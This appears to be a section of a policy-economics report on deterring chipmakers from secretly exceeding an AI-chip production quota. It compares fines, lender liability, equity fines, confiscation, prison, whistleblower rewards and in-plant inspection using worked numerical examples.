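Liability would be harder to justify for companies that didn't know about the run. Judges are likely to reduce a fine on a designer whose foundry deceived it, and the designer would have good grounds to lobby against the law. Requiring proof that a partner knew, or had failed to make the prescribed checks, would make the penalty more credible but would lower p.

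Lenders are the most questionable party to extend liability to. The economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 that making lenders liable can leave the borrower less careful, even though a bank that might have to pay its borrower's fine seems likely to watch the borrower closely. The lender charges more interest in advance because it expects to pay for some of the harm. The borrower then keeps less of its profit when nothing goes wrong, so it has less to lose by causing harm.

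In Che and Spier's example, a taxi owner borrows $300 and takes precautions costing $18 because an accident would cost the owner $200. If the lender had to pay whatever the victim could not collect from the owner, it would demand a repayment of $389, leaving the owner with only $111 to lose. The precautions cut the risk of an accident by ten percentage points, so they would then save the owner $11.10 on average, too little to justify spending $18.

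The same could happen to the small maker. Suppose its bank lends it $1 billion and expects a 2 percent chance each year of having to pay $5 billion of the company's fine. The bank would add $100 million a year to the interest, reducing the company's profit from $0.8 billion to $0.7 billion. Valued at ten times yearly profit, the business would be worth $7 billion instead of $8 billion. A fine on the company could then deter the $5 billion run only if the probability of detection were at least 0.71, up from 0.63.

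Pitchford's remedy was to make lenders liable for only part of the harm. Che and Spier report that some of his main results do not hold in a later model by Lewis and Sappington, in which lenders have more ways to control the borrower. Lender liability could therefore help if banks required wafer records as a condition of the loan, but could do harm if they only raised interest rates.

Che and Spier prefer to limit how much debt can rank ahead of victims' claims. A lender would have first claim on the company's assets up to a fixed amount, and any further lending would rank behind the penalty. If the limit were $1 billion and the small maker borrowed $6 billion against its factories to pay its shareholders, the state could still claim $7 billion of the $8 billion business, compared with $2 billion if there were no limit. Lenders would foresee this and probably refuse most of the loan.

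According to Boomhower, if an oil producer becomes insolvent in Texas, the state's claim for environmental costs ranks ahead of secured lenders' claims, which goes further than Che and Spier suggest.

### Paying in shares

A company with little cash may still be worth a great deal because investors expect it to earn large profits later. In 1981, Coffee proposed an "equity fine" to reach that value. The court would calculate the cash fine needed to deter the crime, then order the company to issue new shares of the same value to a fund for crime victims. An independent trustee would sell the shares at the best available price.

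Suppose a listed chip designer has 1 billion shares priced at $40, so that it is worth $40 billion, but it holds only $3 billion in cash. A $10 billion fine would take a quarter of the company's value, so the state needs to own a quarter of the shares. If N is the number of existing shares, V the value of the company and F the fine, then

new shares = N × F / (V − F).

Here that is 1 billion × 10 / 30, or 333 million new shares. The company now has 1.33 billion shares, each worth $30. The existing shareholders have lost $10 billion, while the company keeps its $3 billion in cash and can still pay its staff and suppliers.

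Coffee would have set the number of shares by their price before the indictment. At $40 each, a $10 billion fine would come to 250 million shares, giving the state 20 percent of the company, worth $8 billion. The state gets less than $10 billion because the new shares also dilute its holding. The gap hardly matters for a small fine, but for a large one the formula above is more accurate.

The table shows how much of each company the state would have to own. It uses the earlier values of $8 billion for the small maker and about $950 billion for TSMC.

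| Fine | Small maker | Designer worth $40 billion | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.6 billion | 70% | 14% | 0.6% |
| $10 billion | More than the whole company | 25% | 1.1% |
| $25 billion | More than the whole company | 63% | 2.6% |
| $50 billion | More than the whole company | More than the whole company | 5.3% |

The equity fine therefore helps most with companies like the designer, which are valuable but short of cash. It lets authorities take most of the small maker's value without closing it or finding a buyer for the whole business. TSMC could pay in cash, so a government would have reason to take shares only if it feared that a cash fine would delay new factories.

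Coffee also expected courts to be more willing to impose equity fines, because the cost falls on shareholders instead of workers and customers. Equity fines would therefore address courts' reluctance as well as firms' limited ability to pay. Managers would also lose, because the fine would reduce the value of their stock options and a large block of shares for sale could make a takeover easier. To avoid losses on their shares, investors might press managers to prevent crime.

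Some of these effects would be weak in the chip industry. Most governments would block a hostile takeover of a leading foundry, and a 1.1 percent stake in TSMC would be too small to threaten its managers. Coffee admitted that share prices at the time did not seem to fall when a company's crimes became public, though he thought larger penalties would change that.

Coffee answered three objections to equity fines. The first was that they would make it harder for risky industries to raise money from investors. He replied that a cash fine does more damage because it takes money the company already has. The second was that equity fines were unconstitutional. He replied that American states could already revoke a convicted company's charter, a harsher penalty than taking some of its shares. The third was that equity fines amounted to "creeping nationalization". He replied that companies short of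 cash often settled civil lawsuits by issuing shares.

Nationalisation is a more serious objection for a chip quota than for ordinary crime, because a government that kept the shares would earn more when the chipmaker sold more chips, and so have less interest in enforcing the quota. Coffee's independent trustee would reduce the problem, especially if the law set a deadline for selling the shares. A state that already owned most of the company would lose little by issuing more shares to itself, so the fine would be costly only if the shares went to an international fund or another country.

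Payment in shares also requires a reliable share price, which a private company does not have. And a foreign court would find it difficult to make a Taiwanese or Chinese company issue shares against the wishes of its own government.

Coffee knew of no clear precedent for fines paid in shares, and criminal courts do not seem to have adopted the idea since. The closest case is probably WorldCom, an American telephone company that collapsed in 2002 after an accounting fraud. In 2003 a judge approved its settlement with the securities regulator, under which it paid $500 million in cash and $250 million in new shares for defrauded investors. The case shows that payment in shares is practical, but it is weak evidence about deterrence because WorldCom was in bankruptcy and agreed to the terms.

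### Taking the chips or their value

Confiscating the undeclared accelerators can reduce the gain as well as increase the penalty. If inspectors found all 175,000 before the seller delivered them, the group would lose the $1.1 billion it had spent making them and earn nothing from them.

After delivery, the buyer would lose the chips, and buyers who expected this would pay less. A buyer who saw a 50 percent chance of immediately losing an accelerator that normally costs $35,000 would pay at most $17,500 for it. The gain from the run would fall from $5 billion to $1.9 billion, and the payment needed at p of 0.5 from $10 billion to $3.9 billion, which the small maker could just afford.

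The effect would be weaker if inspectors took longer. If buyers expected to use the chips for half their working life before any seizure, they would pay up to $26,250. The gain would then be $3.5 billion, and the payment needed would be $6.9 billion.

If the chips have disappeared, a court could order the seller to pay their market value, $6.1 billion. If the law kept this payment outside the cap, the legal maximum for the large maker would rise to $23.6 billion, which would deter the run if p were above 0.21. If the small maker were the seller, it would face $7.1 billion, which would deter the run if p were above 0.70. That threshold would be 0.83 if the court confiscated only the profit.

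Regulators would also have to decide what to do with seized chips. Selling them would bring in money but leave more chips in use than the agreement allows. The state could instead destroy them, or sell them and deduct the same number from the next period's quota. Taking chips from a buyer who had checked the register and received false papers would be unfair, and courts might require compensation.

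### The problem of low detection

All of these penalties depend on the authorities proving a breach. If the law combined them against the small maker and the large designer, the state could take the maker's whole $8 billion business through shares and forfeited bonds, $14.8 billion from the designer under its cap, and $6.1 billion for the value of the chips. The total of $28.9 billion would deter the $5 billion run if p were above 0.17. At a p of 0.1, deterrence would still require a payment of $50 billion.

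Some of the remedies could raise p, the probability of detection. Sureties might inspect factories, designers might count their wafers more carefully, and shareholders might demand stronger internal controls. But wider liability could also lower p. A memory supplier or packager that noticed suspicious orders would normally be a useful witness, but making it liable for having helped would give it a reason to stay silent. Exempting the first company to report a violation from its share of the penalty would restore the incentive to speak, but would reduce the total collected.

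## Deciding when fines alone cannot deter

One division settles whether a fine can deter a covert run. It extends the earlier comparison of G with a company's wealth to all three limits: what the company can pay, what the law allows, and what authorities will impose and collect. If L is the lowest of them, a fine can work only if

p > G / L.

The table below lists G / L as "least p". If it is above 1, no fine within those limits will deter a violation, even with perfect inspection. If it is below 1, the regulator has to judge whether inspectors and prosecutors can achieve that probability.

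### The test applied to the two makers

The large maker could pay $110 billion from its cash and securities, but an EU-style cap would limit the fine to $17.5 billion. A generous guess is that authorities would collect $9 billion, the amount BNP Paribas paid for hiding illegal transactions. The small maker could raise $4 billion, and its fine would be capped at $1 billion. The closest precedent is the $0.5 billion fine on AU Optronics, a company of similar size.

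Willingness is therefore the lowest limit for both makers. The table starts there and adds the measures that raise the limits. All its figures are calculated from the $5 billion example.

| Measures in force | Large maker: lowest limit | Large maker: least p | Small maker: lowest limit | Small maker: least p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9 billion (willingness) | 0.56 | $0.5 billion (willingness) | 10, cannot deter |
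| Cap removed, authorities collect as before | $9 billion (willingness) | 0.56 | $0.5 billion (willingness) | 10, cannot deter |
| Cap kept, authorities always impose it in full | $17.5 billion (legal ceiling) | 0.29 | $1 billion (legal ceiling) | 5, cannot deter |
| Cap removed, bond posted in advance | $50 billion (size of bond) | 0.1 | $4 billion (ability to pay) | 1.25, cannot deter |
| Cap removed, bond, payment in shares | $50 billion (size of bond) | 0.1 | $8 billion (ability to pay) | 0.63 |
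| The same, and a designer with $148 billion in sales pays 10 percent of them | $64.8 billion | 0.08 | $22.8 billion | 0.22 |

Removing the cap alone has no effect, because authorities would not have set fines that high anyway. A legislature that wants a stronger deterrent should find out which limit is lowest before it raises any of them. For the large maker, a bond and a higher ceiling solve most of the problem. For the small maker, no measure aimed at its own money lowers the minimum p below 0.63, and only drawing on a richer partner's money changes the result much.

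The regulator needs a realistic p to compare with these figures. In the earlier example, inspectors found 18 of 20 hidden test runs, so their true detection rate could be between 68 and 99 percent. If prosecutors prove 80 percent of the cases inspectors detect, p lies between 0.54 and 0.79. L already accounts for governments' reluctance to collect fines, so counting it again in p would make fines look less effective than they are.

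A cautious regulator would use 0.54. At that figure, a fine would not quite deter the large maker if authorities act as they have in the past, but would easily deter it if they impose the maximum fine. A fine would not deter the small maker unless the designer also pays.

The answer also depends on which chip price the regulator uses to estimate G. If the quota doubled the price of an accelerator, the same 11,700 wafers would earn about $11 billion. Under the full cap, the minimum p for the large maker would rise from 0.29 to 0.64, above the cautious estimate. The minimum for the small maker would rise from 0.63 to 1.4, even with a bond and payment in shares.

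The table assumes that the gain has already left the company, because a regulator can't count on finding it there.

### Punishing people when the money runs out

If the test fails, a government can punish the people who ordered the run. Economists have debated this for price-fixing since the 1980s. Most of those who applied Gary Becker's model concluded that the law should punish only corporations, and only with fines. Werden and Simon, then economists in the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, rejected both conclusions in *Why Price Fixers Should Go to Prison* (1987). Courts were already jailing a larger share of offenders. In fiscal years 1984 and 1985, they jailed 40 of the 126 people sentenced for price-fixing, or 32 percent. Between 1963 and 1973, fewer than 5 percent of convictions had led to jail.

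Polinsky and Shavell also accept prison, but only once the fine has taken everything the offender has. A fine moves money from the offender to the state, so society as a whole loses little. Prison takes years of the prisoner's freedom and costs the state money. If the fine is still below the offender's wealth, the state can raise it and shorten the sentence by just enough to keep deterrence the same, and so spend less on prison.

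Even then, prison is expensive, because the state must jail the people whom the longer sentence failed to deter. That expense largely disappears if the state punishes only people who violate a clear standard, such as a production quota. People can avoid prison by complying, so the state can threaten a long sentence and rarely have to impose it. The main remaining drawback is the risk of convicting someone by mistake, which is a good reason to reserve prison for concealment and not use it for a miscounted batch.

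The encyclopedia article *Economic Crime* contrasts Werden and Simon, who prefer prison as the stronger deterrent, with Polinsky and Shavell, who want to use up civil penalties first. The dispute matters a great deal for the large maker but hardly at all for the small one, whose money runs out at once. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning supports raising the fine towards $50 billion before jailing anybody at TSMC, while Werden and Simon's supports jailing the managers whatever the company can pay.

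The state may have reason to punish employees even when the company can pay in full. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, imagine a worker whose carelessness could cause a $500,000 accident. Taking care requires effort worth $2,000 to the worker and cuts the risk from 4 percent to 1 percent, which prevents an average of $15,000 in harm. But the most the company can do after an accident is withhold the worker's pay of about $32,000. Reducing the risk of that loss by three percentage points is worth less than $1,000 to the worker, who therefore takes no care. If the state adds a $100,000 fine to the lost pay, the same reduction is worth about $4,000, which is more than the effort, so the worker takes care.

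The case for fining employees as well as the company assumes that a state can collect more from an employee than an employer can, because it can threaten jail for an unpaid fine, and people facing jail will borrow from friends and relatives. This reasoning applies to the plant manager described earlier, who risks only a job by running extra wafers for an important customer while the company risks billions. Ginsburg and Wright (2010), in *Antitrust Sanctions*, go further and would leave corporate fines near their existing level and increase penalties on individuals.

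Employees who face punishment will demand higher pay, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, so part of the penalty returns to the company as a cost. That allows a rough estimate of how much prison adds. Let D be the total sum that the people involved would accept, between them, to serve their sentences. If the company has to compensate them for the risk, the test becomes

p × (L + D) > G.

With the small maker's limit at $8 billion and p at 0.5, D has to exceed $2 billion. If 20 people must know about the run, each would have to require more than $100 million to accept the sentence. Many people would refuse to go to prison for that amount, so prison could plausibly provide the remaining deterrence. If authorities would collect only $0.5 billion from the company, each person would have to require more than $475 million, which is much less plausible.

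The formula probably understates the effect of prison. No court would enforce a promise to pay a manager for a jail term, some people would refuse prison for any amount of money, and everyone who hears the offer becomes a possible witness. But a government that wanted the chips could promise a pardon, and D would then be close to zero.

Longer sentences are also a poor substitute for better detection. Polinsky and Shavell consider the case where disgrace makes the first months in prison the worst, so doubling a sentence less than doubles the fear of it. If managers feel this way, a 10 percent chance of ten years in prison deters them less than a 50 percent chance of two years, though the expected sentence is one year in both cases.

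Besides prison, a quota law could disqualify managers, suspend production licences, exclude the company from public contracts, cut off its access to lithography machines and design software, or shut down a production line.

### Whether informants make a small fine enough

In reply to Werden and Simon, Paolo Buccirossi and Giancarlo Spagnolo calculated in *Optimal Fines in the Era of Whistleblowers* (2007) that rewarding cartel members for reporting one another lowers the smallest fine that deters to below 10 percent of Becker's. For the $5 billion run at p of 0.5, the fine needed would drop from $10 billion to less than $1 billion, which is within the small maker's cap. Fines would then work almost everywhere without prison sentences.

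A simplified example shows why the fine can be so low. Suppose five companies fix prices, each expects to earn another $100 million by continuing, and authorities have a 10 percent chance of catching them. Becker's approach requires a fine of $1 billion on each company. Now suppose that a company that reports the cartel pays nothing and receives the other four companies' fines. It gains by reporting if those fines total more than $100 million, so a fine of just over $25 million each is enough. The authorities' chance of discovering the cartel no longer affects the required fine, because each member now risks being reported by the others.

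A foundry and a designer making a covert run together also have to trust each other, but the discount is smaller for them. In the earlier example, the designer paid the foundry $2.1 billion extra for the wafers. If an informant has to hand back its illegal income, the foundry gains by reporting only if the reward exceeds $2.1 billion. If the reward is 30 percent of the designer's fine, that fine must exceed $7 billion, which is 70 percent of Becker's $10 billion rather than 10 percent. A much smaller reward would tempt the foundry if the law let it keep the $2.1 billion, but the government would then be letting an offender profit from the offence.

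The result fails if one company does everything, because that company has no partner to betray for a reward. Samsung makes logic chips and high-bandwidth memory and also packages chips, so it could in principle complete a run alone. It would be deterred only if p × F exceeded G. Since p cannot exceed 1, the payment F must exceed the full $5 billion gain under any reward scheme.

Employees can still inform on their employer, which makes a penalty more likely. If each person who knows about a production run over the quota has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 40 percent with 10 people and 79 percent with 30. At 79 percent, if every report led to a full penalty, the payment needed to deter the company would be $6.4 billion. A reward would make reporting more likely, since even 10 percent of a $1 billion fine is $100 million, far more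 than an engineer would earn in a lifetime.

Informants are less common than the theory might suggest. According to the *Global antitrust enforcement report*, whistleblowers started 3 percent of the antitrust cases opened in 2025, companies seeking leniency another 11 percent, and complaints 32 percent, though the origin of 29 percent was unknown. A covert wafer run has no overcharged customer to complain, so a quota agreement would have to rely on inspections instead.

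An engineer who reports a national chip champion also takes a larger risk than a sales manager who reports a cartel, because the evidence of a covert production run is in production records, which the company would call trade secrets and the government might call state secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight AI agreements and found that five protect whistleblowers. Two of the eight cap chip production, and they found whistleblower protection in only one of those, not in Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan.

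American enforcers seem to use informants alongside prison rather than in place of it. MoFo's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) describes the Justice Department's Antitrust Division as prioritizing individual prosecutions, prison sentences and whistleblower incentives together. Using both makes sense for chips, because an employee who fears prison has a stronger reason to report first.

### What has deterred companies in practice

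The most encouraging evidence for fines comes from American pulp and paper mills. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution cut the violation rate among mills in the state by about two thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came through the regulator's reputation, since other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

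Those non-monetary sanctions were mild steps such as warning letters, so the study is not evidence against prison as a deterrent. Modest fines can work on American mills because the mills must measure their own discharges and report them regularly. The regulator therefore sees many violations without having to look for them, which makes the probability of detection, p, high. Detection would be similarly likely for chipmakers only if somebody could count their wafers reliably. There are also very few chipmakers, so the first fine would deter few others.

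Research on corporate crime in general gives less support to punishment as a deterrent. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of four approaches: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy, and several treatments at once. Punitive sanctions alone did not significantly deter companies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only approach that did so on its own, though not consistently across all types of study.

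Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend combining measures, as in the responsive regulation that the criminologist John Braithwaite advocates, where a regulator starts with persuasion and escalates against companies that resist. In his reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), Braithwaite praised their review's diligence but noted that most of the underlying studies have limits as tests of deterrence.

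Schell-Busey and colleagues' review should carry only moderate weight. An evidence map by 3ie, an organisation that assesses policy research, gives it a low confidence rating, but gives a high one to an earlier review by largely the same team, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues' *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014). Studies of corporate crime also cover offences as different as pollution and accounting fraud, and very few involve a single decision worth billions. An average effect near zero may mean that fines don't work, or that the fines in the studies were too small.

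Cartel research somewhat supports the idea that the fines were too small. Haucap and colleagues report Bolotova and Connor's finding that total payments by international cartels, including compensation to customers, averaged 18.9 percent of affected sales, with a median of 4.9 percent, while the average overcharge was 27.8 percent. Penalties below the gain could not have deterred companies even if detection had been certain, so this record does not show how companies would respond to a penalty several times the gain.

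Haucap and colleagues also cite a study by Mariuzzo and colleagues of 339 listed companies that the European Commission prosecuted between 1992 and 2015. The study found that fines added less when the reputational penalty was larger, and that they mattered where the market did not punish the company. For a foundry whose customers cannot leave, nearly all the deterrence would have to come from the fine.

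More active enforcement seems to shorten offences. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), also described by Haucap and colleagues, found that cartels became significantly more likely to collapse after 1995, when authorities expanded their pursuit of international cartels. The finding reflects the combined effect of more investigations, higher fines and other changes, so the effect of each is unclear. Together with the paper mill evidence, it suggests that a quota authority with extra money should spend it on finding breaches before raising a fine that companies already consider unlikely.

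### Controlling production in advance

A government can also regulate production directly by checking wafers while the factory makes them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares rules applied beforehand with penalties applied afterwards. It gives four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the offender could pay for the harm, whether the offender might escape a claim, and what each system costs to run.

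Penalties imposed afterwards have an advantage when companies understand the risks of their activity better than a regulator does, because each company can then choose the cheapest precaution. A foundry knows far more than any inspector about yields and machines, but it has no special knowledge of what a buyer's AI system might do, and the agreement already sets how many chips are acceptable. An inspector only needs to count wafers, so this advantage hardly applies.

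The small maker's limited ability to pay clearly favours regulation, as the table showed. The same would be true for every company if the fine had to match the harm, since no chipmaker could pay for a catastrophe. A fine for exceeding the quota avoids part of that problem because it punishes a dangerous act before any disaster, so it can be smaller. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a chemical tank with a 10 percent chance of causing $10 million of damage. A $1 million fine for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine after a spill, and more owners can pay it.

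Companies escape claims most easily when the harm is delayed, spread over many people, or hard to trace to its source. All three would apply to chips made secretly above the quota. Someone could install them in another country, use them years later alongside lawful chips, and train a system whose effects no court could attribute to particular wafers. Punishing the overproduction itself removes the need to trace the harm, but authorities still have to discover it.

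Penalties are usually cheaper to administer than inspections, because courts work only when something goes wrong, while inspectors must be paid every day. But with only a few advanced plants to watch, the cost of inspection is small. If 200 resident inspectors cost $250,000 each a year, the total would be $50 million, which TSMC earns in less than five hours.

Shavell's comparison also assumes that money can make up for the harm. A fine imposed after a covert production run cannot take back an AI system already trained on the chips, since anyone with a copy can keep using it. The fine helps only if it prevents the run, and sometimes it won't, because managers misjudge the odds. If three chipmakers each had a 2 percent chance a year of cheating despite a well-designed fine, the chance of at least one covert run in ten years would be 45 percent. That risk may be tolerable for cartels, but it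 is much harder to accept if one run could cause a disaster.

Inspection can also make an offence small enough for an ordinary fine to deter. Suppose the small maker could process 100 undeclared wafers a day, and inspectors checking counters and cameras would notice within three days. Even if it sold every chip, it would gain at most about $129 million. With p at 0.95, a payment of $136 million, roughly a quarter of what AU Optronics paid, would deter it. The actual gain would be smaller, because an advanced wafer spends around three months in the plant and inspectors could seize it unfinished. The fine is still needed to punish acts such as switching off a camera, but it no longer has to outweigh $5 billion.

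Koopmanschap and Barten describe what such a system would need: tracking each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, a presumption against any transfer outside that system, and a halt to production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They expect this to be technically sufficient today because so few plants exist. However, none of the proposals they compare combines production caps with inspections of chip factories. Two have caps and would track production in other ways, and three have factory inspections but no caps.

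Fines deter least when a state wants the chips for more than profit. If S is the value the state puts on having them, for military use or to get ahead of a rival, a fine deters only if p × F > G + S, and S may be far larger than any company's assets. The state might also order the production run, decline to prosecute, or repay the fine, in which case the company loses nothing, however large F is.

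Only foreign governments can stop a breach of that kind, and they need to learn of it in time to act. Foreign inspectors inside the plant would warn them, and if the state expelled the inspectors, that would be a warning too. The other governments could then cut off machines, parts and memory before the production run finished. No government has yet agreed to let foreign officials halt production at its leading chip factory.
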